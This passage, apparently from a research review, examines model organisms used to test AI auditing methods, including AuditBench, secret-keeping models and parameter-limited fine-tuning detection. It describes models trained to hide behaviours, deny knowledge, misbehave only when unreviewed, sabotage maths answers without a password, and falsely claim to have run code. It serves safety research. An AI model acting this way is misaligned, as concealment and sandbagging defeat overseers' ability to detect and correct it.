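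Further training can also strengthen an implanted behaviour. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained misaligned model organisms to be more consistent, mostly on labels that consistency methods had generated. Depending on the method, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) fell in only 12% to 42% of runs and usually grew in the rest. The better methods did reduce emergent misalignment in about three quarters of runs. An auditor who trains an organism therefore needs to measure the rate of the target behaviour again afterwards, and to compare the result with plain training on unrelated text, such as pirate speech, which could have the same effect.

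### Whether protecting the original makes the behaviour fragile

Keeping an implanted behaviour weak to protect the model's other behaviour might also make it easier to erase. This is a conjecture, but a simple calculation shows how it could happen. Suppose one model organism shows its behaviour 98% of the time and a gentler version shows it 75% of the time, and later training lowers the log-odds of the behaviour by 2 in both. The first falls to 87% and the second to 29%. The first keeps most of its behaviour because it started with higher log-odds, and merging an organism partway back towards the original model removes this kind of surplus.

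The researchers who compared 15 backdoors also trained Qwen3-32B to give wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. In the training examples with the password, the model answered the same kind of problem normally, much like the counterfactual examples used for the medical-bias models. The sabotage survived further training better when the original training data contained fewer of these examples, and the same was true of the 15 backdoors. The researchers' best guess is that the examples keep normal behaviour salient to the model, which makes it easier to restore.

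Other results suggest the opposite. de la Fuente and Conmy found that a behaviour survived later training better when the training data had included the original model's own replies to general questions from the start. This mixture also protected the model's GPQA score. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* reports that replaying earlier data and regularising the training each help a capability last. In the Llama replication, the most durable backdoor came from the shortest training, which used 37 million tokens compared with more than 120 million for the others.

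None of these experiments used a KL penalty against the original model. cds-jb's two medical-advice models would make a good test of its effect, since they differ only in that penalty. A researcher could bring both to the same target rate, then train them on the same ordinary chats and see which one stops giving bad medical advice first.

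## What tests on model organisms can show

Researchers can score auditing methods on an organism with a lasting behaviour because they know which behaviour was implanted. In one project, models keep a single secret and an auditor tries to guess it. In another, AuditBench, an agent investigates models without being told what kind of behaviour to look for.

### Models that keep a secret

For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. The secret-word model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never writes it. The hidden-instruction model follows encoded instructions but denies doing so. The user-gender model answers questions about health or clothes as if it knew the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man), but claims to have no information about the user's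 gender.

The secret-word model, based on the board game Taboo, comes from an earlier paper by four of the same researchers, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025). Other groups can easily reproduce the setup, even with small models and without large synthetic datasets. In the later version, Gemma 2 9B learned each word from 300 conversations full of hints and 150 refusals to reveal it. The word never appeared in the training text, so the model had to infer it.

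Cywiński and colleagues also added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. In an earlier draft, they had trained the secret-word and gender models without it. White-box methods then worked unrealistically well on the secret word, because the narrow training had biased the model's internal states towards that word.

The auditor was a smaller language model that knew what kind of secret to look for. It saw one exchange with the organism, plus the output of one tool:

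- A prefill is an opening that the auditor writes for the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there.
- In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Training to keep a secret may affect only what the model writes as the assistant.
- The logit lens and token similarity both turn an internal state into a list of related tokens.
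- A sparse autoencoder breaks an internal state into many features, each of which has a short description.

The scores below are for prompts that directly demanded the secret. For the word and the gender, the score is the share of correct guesses. For the hidden instruction, it is the similarity between the real instruction and the best of the auditor's five guesses.

| Information given to the auditor | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
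|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| Logit lens | 4% | 21% | 66% |
| Token similarity | 3% | 52% | 58% |
| Sparse autoencoder, descriptions | 1% | 26% | 87% |
| Prefill | 4% | 96% | 95% |
| User sampling | 7% | 97% | 98% |

Prefills and user sampling recovered two of the secrets, the hidden instruction and the gender, almost every time. The gender result is stronger evidence because the prompts did not contain that secret, whereas they did contain the hidden instruction in encoded form. The original model could already decode some of that instruction, so a successful prefill may only have made the model decode it.

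No method worked well for finding the secret word when the prompt demanded that the model reveal it. A model can refuse without drawing on the word, so its internal states often contain no trace of it. When the prompt asked for a hint instead, the model had to draw on the word to answer, and the logit lens raised the auditor's accuracy from 42% to 84%.

As a control, the researchers gave the auditor logit-lens tokens from the original model on the same exchanges. Accuracy fell to 19% because the irrelevant tokens misled the auditor. The gain from the organism's own tokens must therefore come from something that training added.

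### An auditing agent with different tools

Five of AuditBench's 14 behaviours can appear in almost any conversation: the model flatters the user, promotes itself, encourages emotional attachment, becomes more and more cheerful, or agrees with the user's mistakes. The other nine need a particular situation. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, one withholds information from users who might harm animals, one invents citations about AI safety, and one subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others fake solutions to impossible programming problems, put exploitable flaws into reward functions, hide messages about AI welfare in what appears to be synthetic training data, criticise specific AI laws, or defend the dignity of inanimate objects.

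Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, with chat demonstrations or with synthetic documents. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger version of that training. This gave four models for each behaviour and 56 in total.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten predictions of the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if another model judged at least one prediction correct. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

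Three of the tools were prefills, user sampling and text completion. In text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat format. All three tools also came in a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs and returned all the results at once. Petri, an automated auditing program, supplied summaries of test conversations it had already held with the model.

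| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefills, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefills, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

These averages combine results that varied widely between models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two versions trained on documents. If all four versions count equally, its overall average of 58.0% implies a success rate of about 31% on the two trained on demonstrations. A benchmark with fewer document-trained models could have ranked the tools differently.

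The training also affected how well white-box tools worked. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier of the two document-trained versions, but did worse on average than ordinary chat on models that had learned more strongly not to confess. Across all tools, success averaged 51.3% on the easiest version and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

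The scoring is generous because the agent can make nine wrong predictions without penalty. An auditor at a company would have to decide which of ten suspected behaviours was real. The success rate therefore measures how often the agent's predictions include the right behaviour, not how often a tool leads the agent to report an implanted behaviour in a normal model.

### Evidence that the agent failed to use

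Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents often did not use the tool they were given, or used it badly. In two thirds of the audits with unscaffolded text completion, the agent never called it. Agents that could prefill the model's response often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway.

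Tools also distracted agents from approaches that would have worked. The agent found the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits with ordinary chat alone, but in only 37 with Petri summaries. However, its successes with the model that agrees with users' mistakes rose from 17 to 41 with the summaries. Agents with the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering often made models claim misalignment they did not have, so the agent pursued false leads.

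Finally, agents had relevant evidence but did not form the right hypothesis. For the model that faked solutions to programming problems, the agent had sparse autoencoder features related to the input and output formats of such problems, but it still asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Petri's summaries directly described another model's rising enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for flattery.

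Tools did help the agent in some audits. Without one, it identified a document-trained model's opposition to AI laws in 1 of 16 audits, compared with 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. However, the researchers had used this model and 11 others to tune their tools, so this result may overstate how well the tools work on an unfamiliar model.

A low score in AuditBench reflects both the tool and the agent using it, so a more capable agent might do much better with the same tool.

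### Severe organisms and natural organisms

Arcadia Alignment distinguishes between a model organism's severity and its realism. Severity is how strongly and reliably the organism shows the behaviour. An organism is realistic if its behaviour could arise in a plausible development process and it otherwise behaves like a model that a company might release.

Severe model organisms are well suited to stress-testing a method. If a new kind of safety training removes a behaviour from a model that shows it constantly, the training will probably also work on milder cases. How the model acquired the behaviour matters less in these tests, so explicit training is acceptable.

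A behaviour that appears constantly is easy to detect. A severe test of a detection method needs a behaviour that is rare, subtle or well hidden, and that the model does not reveal by accident. The critic who disputed much of Arcadia's evidence of damage made a similar distinction, arguing that an unusually prominent behaviour does no harm in research on extreme characters or emergent misalignment but is a problem in tests of auditing.

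Natural model organisms suit researchers who want to learn how a behaviour arises. If they train a model on demonstrations of flattery, they learn nothing about where flattery normally comes from. Emergent misalignment is more informative because the training data contains no demonstrations of the broad misbehaviour.

Damage is a more serious problem for this second purpose. Nutter and colleagues imagine an organism that learns from synthetic documents to lie about one subject and then lies about others. The lying may have generalised, or the training may have damaged the model's ability to tell what is true, and the result alone does not show which. They had seen this kind of damage in their own organisms, which became more likely to treat fictional characters as real.

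### The premises of the inference

Suppose a method finds the hidden behaviour in most of AuditBench's models, and a company wants to rely on it for a new model of its own. The inference from the organisms to the company's model needs five premises:

1. The behaviour is present in the organism, and the researchers know what it is.
2. The rest of the organism is normal.
3. The method detects the behaviour and not a by-product of training.
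4. The behaviour persists during the test.
5. The result carries over to larger models and to behaviours that arose naturally.

### A behaviour that is present and known

This premise is the main reason for using model organisms. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* points out that in models that misbehave naturally, the ground truth is often unknown and other influences are hard to control.

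Researchers know only what they trained a model to do, and the model may have learned something weaker or something else as well. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) therefore filtered AuditBench's Qwen models before their experiment in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They compared how clearly each model showed its behaviour with the original Qwen, and kept seven.

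An early version of AuditBench also contained an unplanned behaviour. In one part of the training data, a bug made the user's message the training target in an average of 11.2% of the pairs. Some models therefore learned to finish a reply and then invent the user's answer to it, which happened in 20.3% of the sampled transcripts. An auditor who correctly reported this behaviour would have received no credit.

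Researchers can answer much of this objection by measuring how the models behave. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of their 56 models on 50 scenarios meant to bring out its behaviour, and all of them showed it more strongly than the original Llama did. They found the invented user messages by having a language model search 11,060 audit transcripts for unplanned behaviours. After they corrected the data and retrained the affected models, the rate of invented messages in the worst model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. The search also flagged other oddities, but these appeared less than 1% of the time in about 17,000 new replies.

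Such a search covers only the kinds of conversation the agents had. The original model may also have faults that the researchers did not remove. The premise is therefore safer as a claim that the target behaviour is present at a measured rate than as a claim that there is nothing else to find.

### An otherwise normal model

Many released organisms have lost some of the original model's abilities or habits, and this damage can change the result of an audit.

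Defenders of model organisms can argue that the damage is often modest and that not all of it matters. Three of the corrected AuditBench models kept 95.4% of the original Llama's performance on average across four tests of instruction-following. They still had some faults, such as inventing a parameter count for PRISM-4 or wandering off the subject. Whether these faults matter depends on the auditing method. An auditor who asks questions needs a model that can hold a conversation, but analysing adapter weights involves no conversation.

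This reply works only if researchers know which kinds of damage affect their method, and so far they have little more than correlations. It would help more to train a control model on data of the same kind and amount but without the behaviour, and then audit both models. If the method also flags a hidden behaviour in the control, it is probably responding to the damage.

### The behaviour or a by-product of training

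An auditing method can succeed by finding the training data. Narrow training leaves readable traces in a model's internal states, and some AuditBench models repeat passages from their training documents. Text completion, the best tool in AuditBench, is well suited to eliciting such passages from models trained on documents.

User sampling may have worked in a similar way on the model that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When prompted to write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, like those in its training conversations. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 audits. A model that had learned such a bias in ordinary training might never write such messages. The independent researchers who ranked completions by probability also warned that leaked training text can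 make a tool seem more effective than it is.

Some controls can address this objection better than others. In the secret-word test, comparison with the original model shows that the useful tokens came from training. Because the original model had received none of that training, the comparison cannot show whether the tokens came from the secret itself or from another part of the training.

Kane and colleagues used a closer control. They made five organisms from Qwen3-8B, each of which misbehaved only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review its replies. One, for example, then failed to warn users about obvious dangers. Each organism had a twin that was also fine-tuned but behaved well under every system prompt. Ten attacks using prefills and changes of character, with 100 completions each, brought out the bad behaviour equally often in the organisms and their twins. Without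 the twins, somebody might have counted some of those completions as successful detections.

Their own method did tell the twins apart. It fine-tunes a small, randomly chosen fraction of a model's parameters on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, and measures how much the model learns. If $e_p$ is the score for the behaviour after training a fraction $p$ of the parameters, and $e_1$ is the score after training all of them, the result is

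$$R = \frac{e_p}{e_1}$$

Suppose a model scores 80 after full training and 60 after training only 5% of its parameters. Then $R$, the ratio of the second score to the first, is 0.75. If a model without the hidden behaviour also scores 80 after full training but only 10 after training 5% of its parameters, its $R$ is 0.125. In the experiment, every organism learned its own behaviour more fully than its twin did when 5% of the parameters could change.

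Even here a by-product could explain some of the difference, because an organism that has already seen similar text may learn more from it whether or not it has a hidden disposition. To reduce this problem in the test on AuditBench's models, Kane and colleagues used examples of related behaviour, not of the hidden behaviour itself. For the model that opposes AI laws, the examples dismissed safety checks and recommended releasing advanced models quickly. The method still separated all seven organisms from the original Qwen, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the adapter's parameters could change.

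### A behaviour that lasts through the test

When an auditing method trains the model, the training can erase the behaviour, as happened to the model with hidden instructions. Other interventions can also change what they are meant to measure. When Cywiński's team added random noise to the organisms' internal states, the models revealed a few more secrets, but mainly because they wrote less coherently or ignored the question and kept giving hints.

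For most methods, researchers can answer the objection by measuring the target rate again under the conditions of the test.

The method of Kane and colleagues needs a different check, because it deliberately teaches the model the suspected behaviour. The model's head start over a control in learning that behaviour must last, though the behaviour itself need not survive in its original form. The head start disappears if too many parameters can change, because both models then learn the behaviour fully, while if too few can change, neither model learns anything.

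### Larger models and behaviours that arose naturally

The last premise is the hardest to defend. An organism usually gets its behaviour from one short fine-tuning run, whereas a commercial model goes through pretraining, several kinds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that secrets learned through this longer process may be spread more widely through the model and so be harder to extract. Szablewski and colleagues likewise expect behaviours from earlier stages of training to be harder to detect. They also found that the ranking of training methods by readability could differ between two one-billion-parameter models, so a result may fail to carry over even to a model of the same size, let alone one a hundred times larger.

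The effect of model size can go in either direction. Nutter and colleagues used synthetic documents to train the animal-welfare behaviour into DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model. Its preference coherence fell from 67.7 to 56.8, a loss of 16%. After similar training, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B lost about half of their preference coherence, on average over four behaviours. Very large models might therefore suffer less damage, but the evidence is a single training run for one behaviour.

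The best reply is to try the same method on behaviours that nobody implanted, as Kane and colleagues did with two open models. According to earlier research, Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation, whereas Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B do not. They trained all three on 450 distressed replies. With 15% to 25% of the adapter's parameters, Gemma expressed about as much distress as it did after full training, while the other two expressed clearly less than they did after full training.

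The other example was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run. A large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that produced this behaviour, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours.

This is limited evidence that a method developed on organisms can work on natural behaviours in larger models. The researchers already knew which behaviours to look for, and a search that finds no prompt for a behaviour does not prove that the model lacks it. The best fraction of parameters to use also varied. For most of the five organisms, the difference from their twins was largest with 3% to 10% of the parameters, but one that did only part of a task needed 10% to 50%. An auditor of a new model would not know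 in advance which fraction to use. Kane's team also did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

### Whether failure tells more than success

One could argue that a method's failure on a model organism is much stronger evidence than its success. On this view, organisms are easy cases because narrow training makes the behaviour stand out, so a method that fails on them will also fail on harder cases.

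Failure on a model organism is strong evidence that a method won't work on natural behaviours only if a method that does work on them would almost always work on the organism too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method has a 50% chance of working on natural behaviours before it is tested. Methods that don't work on natural behaviours fail on the organism 90% of the time, and methods that do work fail 5% of the time. After a failure, the chance that the method works on natural behaviours drops to about 5%. If some organisms are hard for unrelated reasons, so that a working method fails on them 40% of the time, a failure on one of them lowers the chance only to 31%.

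Several results suggest that model organisms can be hard to audit for reasons that would not apply to other models. Prefills recovered the secret word only 4% of the time, which Cywiński and colleagues attribute to their training having strongly suppressed that English word. The methods did noticeably better when the auditor asked for the word in another language. A model whose secret was not deliberately implanted would not necessarily have a block on a single word.

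Damage may have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens tended to work better on organisms closer to the original model, although the training method may explain this better than the damage does. Either explanation undermines the argument, because in both cases the way the organism was made makes the behaviour harder for the tool to detect.

Behaviours distilled from another trained organism were much harder to read than other implanted behaviours, even when the models showed them at similar rates. Nobody knows whether natural behaviours are more like these or the easier ones.

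Researchers can learn a good deal from a method's failure when they have independent evidence that the organism is easy for that method. An organism trained on 40,000 documents about one subject, with no other data mixed in, should have a strong trace of that training in its activation differences. If a method that reads such differences finds nothing there, it will probably do poorly on a natural behaviour. The same failure would be little evidence against the method if the organism had been trained by distillation. Researchers therefore have to defend the premise that organisms are easy separately for each pair of organism and method.

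### Reporting practices

Szablewski and colleagues recommend matching the target rates of the organisms being compared or, at a minimum, reporting those rates. In their own suite, nearly all versions of a behaviour were within six percentage points of a reference version. AuditBench does not match its models this way, so part of the gap between 51.3% and 22.2% could come from differences in how often or how strongly the versions show their behaviour.

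They also recommend testing each method on organisms that vary in behaviour, training method, data mixture and original model. They suggest including some organisms distilled from a model that learned through preference training, which are easy to make and hard to interpret. On this view, a result from a single organism means little by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly concluded from AuditBench that a benchmark built on one kind of training risks creating false confidence, because nobody knows which kind best approximates future models.

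Results for each kind of organism are more useful than one overall average. The 58.0% for scaffolded text completion combines a success rate above 80% with one of about 31%, and a company that audits a model trained without synthetic documents would care mostly about the lower rate. The number of organisms also matters, because sixteen audits of the same model show how consistent an agent is but not how well the tool would work on a different model with the same behaviour.

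Wang and colleagues would add the off-trigger rate and the preservation scores, so readers can judge how normal each organism is. Researchers should also report whether the method had access to the original model, because methods that compare two models usually do better, and many commercial models have no suitable earlier version to compare with.

Szablewski and colleagues matched target rates within each behaviour, so the rate stayed roughly constant and they could not measure how much it affects detection. Training the same behaviour at several rates, such as 10%, 40% and 80%, would show how quickly a detection method becomes less effective as the behaviour becomes rarer.
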